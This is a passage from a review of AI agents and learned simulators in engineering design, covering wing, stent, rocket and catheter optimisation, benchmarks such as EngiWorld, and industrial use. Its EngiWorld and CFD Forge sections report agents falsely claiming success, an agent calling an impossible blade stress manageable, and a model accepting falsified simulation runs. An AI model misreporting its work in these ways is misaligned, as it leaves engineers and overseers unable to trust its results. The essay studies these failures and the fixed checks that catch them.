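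All the language models in that test date from early 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. GPT-6 Astra's stent designs were still improving at the thirteenth of 14.

### Agents against classical optimisers

The tie in WingBench came under unequal conditions. The agent had the SuperWing records, while the CMA-ES optimisers had 62 CFD results from the benchmark's development. The team also did not match total computation. The agent used about 2,000 of its 4,096 predictions on average and CMA-ES used all 4,096, but the agent also ran a language model and its own code. At high load, the agent's wings were about 4% worse than those of feedback-guided CMA-ES. At low load, they were 4% better than those of the best conventional method. With ten runs per task, small differences could be due to chance.

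The agent's advantage was clearest early in the search. After four CFD runs at nominal load, it averaged 31.09, compared with 28.73 for feedback-guided CMA-ES. This would matter to a designer who can run the solver only a few times.

The agent sometimes got its results by running CMA-ES itself. In one run, a wing scored 33.15 in the solver, well below AeroTransformer's prediction, so the agent changed its search to penalize wings far from any in the training data. The next wing scored 33.40, and the one after that was no better.

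In a low-load run, the agent first tried a wing swept back by 47.7 degrees, which the meshing program rejected. A wing swept by 37.1 degrees scored 16.04. The agent later increased the sweep and thinned the root of the wing together, and the solver ran out of time. It wasted another attempt on an almost identical wing. Then it returned to the wing that had worked and changed one thing at a time, as engineers do to find out which change caused a problem. Changing only the sweep raised the score to 16.35, and a smaller change in thickness raised it to 16.64.

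Two agents with extra reasoning steps were not consistently better than the plain agent after four CFD runs. One wrote a reflection after every result, and the other compared four plans before acting. The planning agent's notes contained the word "placeholder" in 20 of its 120 decisions, which suggests that some of the plans were empty.

The language model was a small part of the expense, at about $2.40 per 32-run search. The solver took about 1,400 core-hours per search, including grading, or $70 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. A designer could therefore pay for a much better language model without raising the total by much.

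The stent experiment is the strongest evidence for agents. The agent could set about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model, from the width of the struts to small bumps on the edge of each bend. It could run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. The new design had to match the original's expanded width, use no more metal and shorten no more as it expanded. The agent reduced strain by 32%, measured as the level that only the six worst bends exceed. Three quarters of the improvement came from the first three designs. The language model cost $19.44.

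Starostina and colleagues gave the same number of simulations to Tosca, a commercial program that moves points on a part's surface to even out the stress. It improved the original stent by 10% and then stalled, because it can only make small local changes and the original needed different proportions. When Tosca started from a quick redesign by the language model, the result was 20% better than the original. The team does not rule out that Tosca could match the agent, because an expert might set it up better.

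The search was smaller than the figure of 1,650 suggests, because the agent usually gave whole groups of bends the same shape. Most of its designs needed only 27 to 40 separate numbers. A classical optimiser could have searched those numbers if an engineer had chosen the groups. Choosing the groups was a large part of what the agent contributed.

The agents had less of an advantage on smaller problems. Four language models each ran three times on a plate with a hole, which agents could describe with up to 26 numbers, and they beat Tosca in nine of the 12 runs. For a single stent bend described by four numbers, Bayesian optimisation, a classical method that fits a statistical model to past results, cut the strain by 8.6% to 15.4%. Complete runs by language models cut it by 10.1% to 22.3%, but only one of the six models beat the typical Bayesian result in two of its three runs. Starostina's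 team concludes that agents do better than other methods when a design has more numbers to set than there are simulations available.

A wing in cruise fits this description less well than a stent does, because the adjoint method, which WingBench did not include, handles many shape variables well. The stent's strain measure has no ready-made adjoint, because the simulation involves permanent bending and contact between surfaces. Agents may therefore be more useful for structures, mechanisms and crash safety than for reducing cruise drag.

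Fazliani and colleagues found that a method's success on one task was almost unrelated to its success on another. They ranked the optimisers on each task and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average agreement was 0.013, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Bayesian optimisation had the best typical rank after the full budget of evaluations. ShapeEvolve, the team's own method based on a language model, ranked in the middle overall but clearly won the combat-drone task, where Bayesian optimisation was among the weakest. At least some of the ShapeEvolve runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

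*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a system of agents that designs compressor blades, which squeeze the air entering a jet engine. On one blade, its language model beat two classical methods, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, raising the predicted efficiency by 1.61% and the pressure ratio by 3.02% over the starting blade. The language model chose the centre and spread of each new batch of candidates. CMA-ES does the same job with a formula, but the comparison did not include it, so there is reason for caution about this single win.

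Simonds used RocketBench to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 64 rocket designs at a time, the simulator scored them, and training made the model more likely to produce designs like the high-scoring ones. The trained model scored 79.98 on the altitude task and 95.6 on the landing task, higher than the human's best score on both.

The person had ten attempts, and the model passed that person's scores after about 3,000 simulated rockets. Simonds did not report how a classical optimiser would do with 3,000 simulations, so the results don't show whether the language model was necessary. The approach also depends on simulations that take little computing time. At WingBench's 30 core-hours per evaluation, 3,000 evaluations would take about 90,000 core-hours, enough for about 90 of WingBench's full searches.

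### Whether the gains survive a better check

Each of these scores depends on the accuracy of the simulation that produced it. The stent team optimised with a simplified simulation that left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon. They then ran one design from their pilot sessions through a more complete simulation, which takes 17 to 39 hours and includes crimping and damage to the metal. On the strain measure, this design was 25% better than the original in the simplified simulation but 14% better in the more complete one.

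Damage at the worst spot was 63% lower, but the new stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing bends touched when it was fully crimped. The simplified simulation could not show this contact. The team did not run the complete simulation on the final design, which had the 32% gain, and nobody built either stent.

The rocket that landed within 12 metres of its target did so in a simulator, RocketPy, with known wind. RocketPy has matched the peak altitude of real flights to within 2%. On a flight to 3,048 metres, 2% is 61 metres, so a real rocket would probably miss its target by more than 12 metres.

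The TurboAgent demonstration has a worse problem. The user asked for a blade with a given airflow, pressure ratio and efficiency, and the system generated ten, simulated them and recommended one. Its structural program had calculated a maximum stress of 10.6 gigapascals in that blade. Strong titanium alloys yield at about 1 gigapascal, so either the blade would break or the calculation was wrong. The agent called the stress "high but manageable" and wrote that it was within the limits of advanced compressor alloys. Du and colleagues present the exchange as an example of the agent weighing aerodynamics against strength.

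An engineer would have recognised that number as impossible. The system did not, although it had run the right kind of program and copied the result correctly. The agents in this demonstration ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and a stronger model might have caught the mistake. A simple rule that rejects any blade whose stress exceeds its material's yield stress would also have caught it.

### What people had fixed in advance

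In all these experiments, people chose what the AI could change, how to score its designs, and almost always how to set up the simulation. Each choice removes a large part of the design problem.

The WingBench score depends only on aerodynamics, so a wing loses no points for being too heavy, or too thin to hold its fuel, although extra weight can easily cancel a gain in L/D. In RocketBench, models chose from short lists of motors and materials, and Simonds wrote the scoring formula. Low cost was worth 15 of the 100 points on the altitude task, and using a $520 motor alone took away 7.8 of them. The 3.4-point gap between the trained model and the person could therefore come from a cheaper motor rather than a more accurate flight.

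Researchers need to define the score carefully, because a search will find designs that satisfy a loose rule without being better. In an early trial, the stent team expressed the limit on shortening as a percentage of the stent's length. Two of the language model's three answers made the stent longer, which lowered the percentage without improving the stent. The team then changed the limit to a fixed number of millimetres.

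The largest part of the preparation was deciding which features of the stent the agent could change, and by how much. At the end of its pilot sessions, the agent listed changes it had wanted to make but had no option for, such as reinforcing the shoulders of a bend, and the researchers added these options to the next version. They did not let the agent control the simulation set-up. In a separate test, they asked six language models to write the set-up for a simple bar whose best design was already known. Five of the six usually produced a working study, but the weakest accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and reported success.

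Simulations are also more reliable when the design problem is narrower. TurboAgent describes a blade with 21 numbers and generates new blades from a database built around one existing rotor. The solver reached an answer for 124 of 130 blades (95%). In WingBench, where searches could move far from the SuperWing data, only 40% of evaluations returned a score. The difference is probably mostly due to how far each system could move from known designs, and a new type of aircraft would be further from them than anything in WingBench.

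Two groups of tasks in ShapeBench come closer to the whole-aircraft claim, because they involve the choices that engineers make in conceptual design. In one group, a search sets ten features of a reference airliner to minimise the fuel it needs. Four of these are choices between distinct options, which gradient methods handle badly. An aircraft-sizing program that accounts for weight as well as drag evaluates each design in about 90 seconds. Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm optimisation did best, ahead of the methods based on language models. People had chosen the type of aircraft and the ten features before the search began.

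## AI agents tested on professional engineering work

The searches for better wings and stents started from a problem people had already set up and ended with a shape and a score. Much engineering work happens before and after that. Engineers have to turn requirements into a list of parts, draw the parts, set up the simulations and decide whether to trust the results. The files then go to other programs and eventually to a machine tool. Several teams have tested how well AI does this work.

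### Designs graded by simulation

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analogue chips, robotics and signal processing. Aerodynamics is not among them, but control, structures and mechanical systems are part of designing an aircraft.

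A design task rarely has a single right answer. For example, infinitely many controllers could keep a stirred tank at the right temperature. EngDesign therefore grades by simulation. A script extracts the design from the model's reply and runs it in a program such as a circuit simulator or structural solver. The design passes if it meets every requirement, and a partly successful one can still earn some of the 100 points.

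OpenAI's o3 had the best overall result in 2025, passing 34.4% of its attempts, while GPT-4o passed 15.7%. The best model in robotics passed 69%, but the best in mechanical systems passed only 29%, or six of 21 attempts. Every model failed every attempt at the five analogue chip tasks. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a baseline and don't show what current models can do. The models also didn't have to do most of the practical work in EngDesign, because the researchers' scripts operated the simulators.

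### Working in engineers' own software

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on practical engineering work. Its 1,301 tasks cover 26 programs, including SolidWorks and AutoCAD for drawing parts and Ansys, Abaqus and OpenFOAM for simulation. Other tasks involve circuit boards, buildings, 3D graphics and instructions for machine tools. In some tasks the agent types commands and scripts, and in others it works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

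When the agent stops, a checking program reopens its files and measures their contents. For example, it might check that a bolt hole contains no more than 0.1 cubic millimetres of leftover material. An agent that misses any requirement scores zero for the task. Design optimisation is scored differently, and a design that satisfies every constraint gets a score between 0 and 1 for its quality.

The team ran seven models, released between July and September 2026, on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. The other five scored between 16.7 and 26.3. All seven models scored zero on 129 tasks, and all seven solved 30. The top two models were released in July, before GPT-6 Astra, which redesigned the stent.

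The last column of the table compares each type of task with ordinary tasks done by the same model in the same program, because some programs are easier for agents than others.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of the ordinary score kept, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work in one named program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 | 100% |
| Building a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 68% |
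| Improving a design within constraints | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 64% |
| Choosing the right program, then doing the task | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 30% |
| Passing work through several programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 11% |
| Free choice of software on a bare computer | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 | not compared |

Agents did worst at manufacturing, where the work is mostly planning the path of a cutting tool. No model scored above 12.5 on the 16 manufacturing tasks, the equivalent of solving two, and two models scored zero. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.5. These results give little support to the claim that AI could design a whole aircraft, since detail design depends heavily on both kinds of work.

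Performance also depends on how an agent operates the software. On tasks done by typing commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 48.6, but DeepSeek cost $0.54 per task compared with $8.96 for Claude. On tasks done from screenshots, DeepSeek scored 2.0 and Claude 40.5. An engineering firm that could run its software entirely through scripts might therefore get much more from a cheap model.

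Of 231 optimisation runs, 169 scored zero, nearly always because the design broke a constraint, so the checker never measured its quality. A positive score doesn't always mean the agent improved the design. In one surface-fitting task, the starting design would already have scored 0.880. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 0.892, but Gemini 3.7 Flash returned a worse surface than the one it was given and still scored 0.804.

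### Passing files between programs

Only six of the 168 runs that had to pass work through several programs succeeded. In one such task, the agent takes a board's dimensions from KiCad, a circuit-board program, and builds an enclosure in OpenSCAD. It then assembles the parts and checks clearances in FreeCAD, and makes a picture in Blender. It has to deliver 18 files, and a mistake in one can make the later ones useless.

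Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can often fail at a long chain of steps. If it got each of 18 files right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 18 right in only 40% of runs. At 83% per file, it would succeed in about 3.5% of runs, which is close to the rate Gao and colleagues observed across all the multi-program tasks.

The team examined four failed runs in detail. In one, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. The agent corrected the units, but the error came back after a crash, and the run ended at its limit of 300 turns (calls to the model for its next actions). In another, the agent produced all 18 files but misnamed a table column, so the checker couldn't find the diameter of a mounting hole and stopped before checking the geometry.

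A third run failed on what looks like a technicality. The agent had to pull on a metal bar by entering a force or a displacement. It entered a pressure of 11.111 megapascals on the bar's 30 × 3 mm end instead, which gives the correct load of 1,000 newtons. In the fourth run, the agent tried to edit some text and deleted everything on the drawing.

Ten of the targets also exist in a version without the prescribed chain of programs. The agent starts on a computer with no engineering software, installs whatever it chooses, and delivers one 3D file of the finished assembly. Agents attempted four targets both ways. All 28 runs with the prescribed programs failed, while 13 of 28 succeeded when the agents chose their own software. Six models solved one target, four solved another, three solved a third, and none solved the fourth.

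Gao and colleagues conclude that hand-offs between programs are the main obstacle. The comparison only partly supports this, because the free version lets the agent choose its tools and also requires one file instead of 18. In one prescribed run, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed before the checker measured the part because its log was 478 bytes and the minimum was 500. Qwen3.8 Max ran out of turns with the same log missing. Both models built the same mount correctly in the free version.

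The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can produce the geometry, and weaker evidence about why the chains fail. An aircraft maker can't simply drop the hand-offs, because its teams use different programs and the regulator needs records of how the design was checked. But a failure over 22 missing bytes is weak evidence that an agent can't produce useful records.

### Reporting success too early

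In most of their failures, the two strongest models reported that they had finished when the work was wrong. This happened in 162 of the 186 analysed failures by GPT-5.6 Sol (87%) and 124 of the 167 by Claude Opus 5 (74%). The share was 40% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of its other failures came from running out of turns.

This is partly because an agent can wrongly treat a task as finished only if it doesn't run out of turns first. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of turns only 24 times, compared with 133 for Gemini. Once a model is fast enough to finish, most of its remaining failures are errors it didn't detect.

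The agents missed these errors because they did not check their files well enough against the requirements. In its free-choice run at the mount, GPT-5.6 Sol reported success with 3.7 cubic millimetres of material left in a bolt hole, 37 times the allowance. A picture of the part is a poor check because it can show that a hole exists but can't confirm that the depth and angle are exact. When Gao and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol view images during tasks without a drawing, its score fell from 48.1 to 41.5. They suggest that such images can prompt unnecessary changes.

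At most 120 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 306 runs earned any credit, while 162 ended in a false report of success, so its reports of success were wrong more often than right. An engineer would have to check every file, which could take up much of the time saved. Across all the models, agents reported that they had failed in only 48 of the 1,506 failures analysed.

### Letting fixed code accept the result

One response is to take the decision about success away from the language model, as *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, October 2026) does for flow simulations. The language model reads an engineer's request, extracts values such as the flow speed, and studies the results of each run. It then proposes one action from a short list, such as continuing the run or using a finer grid. Ordinary code builds the grid, runs the solver and measures the results, and only that code can accept them.

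The system handles two kinds of flow, through a nozzle and over a step in a supersonic channel. In 19 recorded sessions, the model made 28 proposals and the code rejected three. In one session, the engineer asked whether the answer depended on the grid. The model refined the grid, found that both solutions passed their checks, and proposed accepting the result. The code rejected the proposal because nobody had set a limit on how much the answer could change between grids.

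The checks cover problems that are easy to miss. After one millisecond of simulated time, the flow at the exit of one nozzle matched theory to within 0.7%, but it was still changing at ten times the permitted rate. The code extended the run to six milliseconds before accepting it.

A simulation of airflow around a cube, which the team ran outside the agent system, was more misleading. The average drag had settled to within 0.075%, so an engineer interested only in drag might have stopped there. But the sideways force was still growing. Its average size had doubled during the period the team examined, and the run failed a check on that force.

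To test what the fixed checks contribute, Oza and colleagues replayed 36 recorded situations, including 18 in which they had falsified one measurement so that the run should be rejected. The evidence given to the model showed 13 of these faults. Without the checks, the model accepted 12 of the 13 in all three repeats. One of the faults was a field stating that the solver had not completed. The model usually reasoned that the run had reached its planned end time.

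When given the results of the checks, the same model accepted none of the faulty runs. It never disputed a failed check, so the experiment didn't test whether the code can restrain a model that does. The two set-ups also had different instructions, and the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was small. A stronger model might judge better without the check results.

A simple fixed rule with no language model gave the same verdicts as the full system on whether to trust a run, so the language model added nothing measurable to that decision. It may still help interpret requests and explain results, but the comparison didn't measure this.

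Fixed code makes mistakes too. In an early session, a check misclassified a harmless start-up message as a fatal error and stopped a healthy run. Someone also has to write the checks for each new kind of flow, including one to catch the misleading steady solutions that solvers can produce near stall.

### A rocket chamber from requirements to final checks

*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar division of labour to a longer job. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a preliminary design for a small rocket thrust chamber, the part where the propellants burn and leave through the nozzle. The chamber was meant to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen and produce 500 newtons of thrust, about the weight of a 51 kg person.

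The agent plans the work, chooses the next tool and passes results between programs. Established programs calculate performance, cooling and stress, and fixed rules reject any design that breaks a limit. Engineers approve the requirements, any important change and the final choice.

The first attempt failed at cooling. The agent had chosen the mixture of oxygen and kerosene that gives the most thrust for the propellant used. The kerosene cools the chamber by flowing through channels in its wall before burning, and none of 74 channel designs met all the limits. An engineer had agreed in advance that the agent could use more kerosene if this happened, which lowers the burning temperature and sends more coolant through the wall. At 1.09 kg of oxygen per kilogram of kerosene, eight of 70 designs were acceptable. Trade-offs like this between disciplines make aircraft design difficult, although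 here the engineer had already provided the remedy.

The agent also caught one of its own mistakes. After a stress calculation had passed, the agent noticed that the temperatures in it belonged to a different cooling design, so it corrected them and reran the calculation. The EngiWorld agents often failed to make this sort of check, but this single recorded case doesn't show how reliably the agent would make it.

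Two versions, one with four injectors (the nozzles that spray propellant into the chamber) and one with five, went on to the detailed simulations. The five-injector version failed because the oxygen flow to one injector differed from the average by 6.5%, above the 5% limit. In the four-injector version, the highest stress along the part of the injector plate that the team checked was 254 megapascals. The metal yields at about 350 megapascals, so the design has a margin of 1.38, above the required 1.2.

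In the combustion simulation, the selected chamber produced 472 newtons of thrust, 5.7% below the requirement. He and colleagues accepted this because it was within their 10% limit for this stage and the simulation makes simplifying assumptions. An engineer would still have to find out whether the shortfall is real. The team built no hardware and notes that the chamber would need cold-flow and firing tests.

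He and colleagues also tested how the system handles a late change. When they changed the oxygen ratio from 1.09 to 1.095, it marked 24 earlier results as out of date and listed the stages to repeat. With tracking switched off, it marked none. In a separate test, it stopped an old geometry file from entering the stress program. Ordinary code does this tracking, and the language model made no new decisions in the tests. Outdated files are a common danger when many teams work on one design, so this code could be useful with any agent.

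### Listing the parts of a rescue drone

The rocket team already knew what parts a thrust chamber has, but engineers designing a new kind of aircraft first have to decide on its system architecture, meaning which components it needs and how they connect. Marini and Krus's *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* tested language models on this step in September 2026, with the design of a heavy drone that would lift people out of flash floods.

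Five language models each wrote code for a diagram of the drone's components and the flows of power and signals between them. Each model did this with four increasingly detailed prompts. Marini and Krus then counted how many of 32 expected elements were missing. These elements covered areas such as power, flight control, the hoist and the parachute.

| Prompt | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Nemotron 3 Super | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
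|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 23 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| With a role and modelling rules | 22 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| With example code for subsystems as well | 16 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With background documents as well | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rules alone made the three largest models leave out more of the parts on the checklist. Example code helped them greatly, and two of them then left out none. If the examples already named parts on the checklist, some of this improvement came from copying. An engineer might not mind, since reusing proven subsystems is normal practice, but a person would still have supplied some of the architecture.

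Each number comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance. None of the models is newer than spring 2026. The checklist records only whether a part is present. A diagram with all 32 elements could describe a drone too heavy to take off, because the models did not have to calculate its weight, power or the load it could lift.

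## Hardware designed with AI, and the use of learned physics in industry

The rocket chamber that GPT-5.6 Sol helped design exists only as computer files. In spring 2026, undergraduates at MIT used similar language models to design jet engines, which they then had to build and run.

### Jet engines built by students

MIT called the competition the JARVIS Challenge, short for Jet-engine AI Research and Validation Intensive Sprint. According to MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, each team had four weeks to design, make, assemble and test a small engine, with AI as its main engineering partner. The engine had to burn Jet-A, an ordinary airliner fuel, produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust (about 220 to 445 newtons) and complete five 60-second runs.

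Thirty-one students took part in seven teams, ranging from a group of first-years to groups of mostly final-year students. Many knew little about turbomachinery, and many had never seen the inside of a gas turbine. They had practically unlimited use of leading language models through Parley, an MIT platform that let the organisers see the students' prompts. They also had professional design software, machine shops and test rigs. Faculty members were there for safety, reviewed progress every week, and gave hints but not answers. For example, Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, might ask a team whether it knew what a rabbet fit was (a stepped joint that keeps two parts lined up).

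The models were most useful at the start. Teams used them to summarise textbooks, learn the design software, find references, build spreadsheets and compare design options. One team set up an agent as its project manager. Problems began in the second week, when the teams had to draw parts in detail, order them and build test combustors. Students found that the models invented facts, agreed with them too readily and lacked physical understanding. MIT does not describe individual mistakes, so it is hard to know how serious they were or whether a solver would have caught them. John Zhang, a teaching assistant, noticed that students who got no useful answers early on often gave up on AI.

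Three teams reached the final. One of them, Fast and Fractured, used AI heavily to compare engine layouts and arrived at a workable design, although no member had worked on gas turbines before. It was the only finalist whose small test combustor lit on the first attempt. Suppliers then delayed the team week after week. The rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized in the full engine test.

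MIT does not give the cause, but the gap between a rotor and its housing is hard to get right. Gas leaks past the blades if the gap is too wide, and a narrow gap can close as the engine heats up. The radius of a nickel-alloy wheel 100 mm across grows by about 0.4 mm when the wheel warms by 600°C. The housing expands too, but by a different amount and at a different rate.

The winning team, 811 Crew, built an engine that started, switched to Jet-A and produced net thrust. MIT does not report how much thrust it produced, or whether it completed the five runs. The team resisted using AI throughout. Elizabeth Tupaj, a member, said that AI "can't do design" at its present level, and that a design becomes unreliable once the engineer no longer knows what is going on. Her team also needed less help than most because it had people who knew the design software, mechanical engineers who could build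 things, and aerospace engineers who had taken courses on gas turbines.

The result is hard to interpret because the older students relied on what they knew, while the younger ones used Parley more. Zachary Cordero, one of the professors in charge, said that performance correlated strongly with year in school. A team that used little AI was therefore likely to be experienced, and experience alone could explain why it won. A controlled trial would have formed equally experienced teams and randomly chosen which ones could use AI.

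The challenge also did not measure how much time AI saves, because no team had to work without it. Spakovszky concluded that AI can "substantially accelerate" safety-critical hardware engineering, and he may be right, since a group of gas turbine novices got as far as a running combustor. But there was no similar group without AI. The ranking at the top also depended on a single mechanical failure. If the gap in Fast and Fractured's engine had been slightly wider, the team that relied heavily on AI might have won.

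### A catheter shaped by a neural operator

The students used chatbots, which had not learned physics from simulations. Researchers at Caltech used a learned simulator to choose a shape for a urinary catheter meant to stop bacteria from swimming up it into the patient, then built and tested the catheter. Urine flows slowly near the wall of the tube, and the flow there turns bacteria to face upstream, so they can climb along the wall. The design in *AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds triangular obstacles to the wall. The slope of an obstacle sends bacteria off in a new direction, and the faster flow around its tip turns them back downstream.

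Four numbers described the shape: the height of each triangle, the length of its base, the position of its tip and the spacing between triangles. The researchers simulated 1,000 shapes and used the results to train a version of the Fourier neural operator that can handle irregular boundaries. They then followed its gradient to a shape that performed about 20% better than those in the training data. An ordinary simulation confirmed the prediction.

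People still determined part of the design. Taller triangles disturb the bacteria more but eventually block the tube, so the team capped the height at 30% of the channel's width. The optimised height was 30.0 micrometres in a 100-micrometre channel, exactly at the cap. The program scored designs only on where the bacteria went, so without the cap it would probably have made the triangles taller.

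In a preprint of the paper, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) reported that the trained model found the best shape in 15 seconds, compared with three days for a traditional solver. According to the published paper, the training simulations took 10 hours on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), or 500 GPU-hours, and the training took another 20 minutes. Including the simulations and training, the learned approach was about seven times faster than the traditional search. But if the traditional search ran on one GPU, it used only 72 GPU-hours, so the learned approach used about seven times as much computing.

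The team first tested the shape in a flat channel under a microscope. Bacteria collected near a sharp corner, where the liquid hardly moved, so the researchers rounded the corners themselves. They then scaled the design up to a tube 1.6 mm wide and 3D-printed it. They left one end of the tube in a reservoir of *E. coli* for an hour, cut the tube into pieces and counted the bacteria in each. With no flow, the new tube had about a tenth as many bacteria as a smooth one at the same distance. With a flow of 8.9 millilitres an hour, it had less than a hundredth as many. Caltech's *Aided by AI, new catheter design prevents bacterial infections* gives only the hundredfold figure.

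This is good evidence that a learned simulator can lead to a better physical object. However, the laboratory tests covered only one species over one hour, while patients may keep a catheter for days or weeks. The team also says the shape can't stop upstream swimming completely.

The problem was also much easier than designing a wing. The flow in a catheter is slow and smooth, with a Reynolds number of around 1, while the flow over an airliner's wing is turbulent, with a Reynolds number in the tens of millions. The improvement was so large that the simulator did not have to be very accurate. Zhou's team used its simulations to guide the experiments and did not expect them to predict the bacteria counts.

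### An antenna that evolved

Computers designed hardware that flew long before neural operators existed. On 22 March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, carrying antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm scores a batch of designs, keeps the best, randomly alters and combines them, and repeats this for many generations.

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes two such algorithms, one that allowed only plain wire arms and one that allowed the arms to branch. The team built the best antenna from each, and both performed about as well as an antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. NASA changed the requirements while the antennas were going through flight tests. The team made small changes to the algorithms, mainly to the scoring rule, and within a month had designed, built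 and tested two new prototypes. One of the new designs became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

A simulation program based on the known equations for radio waves scored the candidates, much as a solver scores an agent's wings in WingBench, and the algorithms themselves had not learned any physics. The approach worked well partly because the antenna was small, quick to simulate and easy to build. The same method is also used for aircraft shapes. *Machine Optimised Flying Wing Design With FreeCAD* (Hinchliffe, 2026) describes a program that adjusted 11 shape settings of an uncrewed glider after each CFD run.

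The month-long redesign is the most relevant part for aircraft because requirements often change late, when changing a design by hand takes a lot of work. An automatic search can run again with a new score.

### Vehicles that have flown

Two aircraft from 2026 are said to have been designed very quickly, and both have flown. Whether they show that AI can design an aircraft depends on which decisions the AI made.

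The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, presented a test vehicle called Aires Tide as its first AI-designed flight vehicle. According to 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle*, teams dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May. The agency says it cost about one-fifteenth as much as a conventionally built system and took one-seventh of the time.

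Neither the agency's statement nor the article specifies what the AI decided. The agency credits AI, two of its largest supercomputers and 3D printing, "while keeping human judgment firmly at the center". The AI might have chosen the outer shape, replaced some simulations, or done something smaller. The cost and time figures are also hard to use, because the agency does not name the conventional system it used for comparison. A dropped vehicle needs to be stable and survive the fall, but it does not have to cruise efficiently, so the flights do not test the sort of wing design that Anandkumar has in mind.

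Venom, a jet-powered prototype of an uncrewed strike aircraft, went from the start of design to a flight test in 71 days, according to its makers, Mach Industries and Divergent Technologies (Defense Daily, *Venom Prototype Flew 71 Days After Design Start*). Divergent (2026) says that Mach set the requirements and overall layout and reused electronics and simulation software from aircraft that had already flown, while Divergent designed the structure digitally and 3D-printed the wings, fuselage, skins and control surfaces as large single pieces.

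Divergent's announcement does not mention AI. 3D Printing Industry says the company's production system includes AI-driven design, so software may well have worked out where to put the metal. But people chose the layout, and the announcement does not attribute the aerodynamic shape to a learned simulator. Much of the development speed probably came from reusing proven electronics and from printing structures that would otherwise have needed hundreds of parts and special tools. Venom is good evidence that a small team can develop a simple aircraft very quickly, but weak evidence that AI can design one.

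### Learned simulators in car and aircraft companies

The clearest industrial use of learned physics is in cars. Carmakers and software firms usually call their learned simulators "large physics models" or "physics AI". General Motors (GM) began using one in late 2025 or early 2026, according to Genkina's IEEE Spectrum article *AI Models Trained on Physics Are Changing Engineering*. Before that, a stylist sent a 3D drawing of a car to aerodynamics specialists, who ran simulations for about two weeks and reported the drag coefficient. GM's model, which was trained on such simulations, estimates the drag from the 3D drawing in minutes.

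GM's stylists used to keep working while they waited for results, so the results described a shape they had already changed, Bryan Styles of GM explained in Fast Company's *AI is eliminating one of the biggest bottlenecks of car design*. Now the stylist and the aerodynamicist can sit together and watch the estimate change as the surface does. GM uses the model on its next products. To prepare it for the changes a stylist might make, GM's researchers altered the surfaces of a variety of vehicles before simulating them. They also keep separate models for different types of car, such as SUVs and sedans.

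Rene Strauss, who directs virtual integration engineering at GM, told Genkina that accuracy is not a big concern at this stage, because engineers settle the finer details later. Near the launch, they test a physical model of the car in a wind tunnel, and the measured drag feeds into the official fuel economy figure. This is a sensible use of a learned simulator, because it speeds up early choices, where an error of a few per cent does little harm, and the final drag figure is still measured. The example supports the analysis claim, although people still draw the car.

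Jaguar Land Rover does something similar with software from Neural Concept, a Swiss startup, and often runs hundreds or thousands of aerodynamic analyses a day. IBM and Dallara, an Italian maker of racing cars, compared several versions of a rear diffuser, the part of the underfloor that helps hold the car on the road. IBM (2026) reports that its model picked the same best version as CFD, with roughly the same error margins. Agreement on the best version is more useful to a designer than a low average error, because designers use the tool to choose between versions. But this was a single comparison, and IBM does not say how close the runners-up were.

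PhysicsX sells to aerospace firms as well as carmakers, and released its aeroplane tool, LGM-Aero, in December 2024. The tool's training data included 25 million geometries, but most of them presumably came without simulation results, since Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization* reports that PhysicsX used tens of thousands of simulations of airflow and structures. The simulated shapes were generic, and customers are meant to tune the model with simulations of their own products. AeroTransformer similarly needed several hundred solver runs on a new family of wings before its errors became small. Jacomo Corbo, a co-founder of PhysicsX, told The Next Web at the launch that LGM-Aero matched the accuracy of numerical simulation, but he gave no test results there. Luminary Cloud's Shift Wing is a similar tool for transonic wings.

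Northrop Grumman, a large US defence and space company, has worked with the simulation company Flexcompute on a learned model for spacecraft docking. Exhaust from a docking spacecraft's thrusters spreads out in the vacuum and pushes on nearby structures, and engineers have to predict that push to control the approach. Flexcompute (2026) says that conventional methods often need millions of simulations, while its model predicts the push in seconds and estimates its own uncertainty. The uncertainty estimate would be valuable because learned simulators tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar cases. However, the announcement includes no error figures, and ground tests of exhaust in a vacuum are difficult, so this model is harder to check than one for a car.

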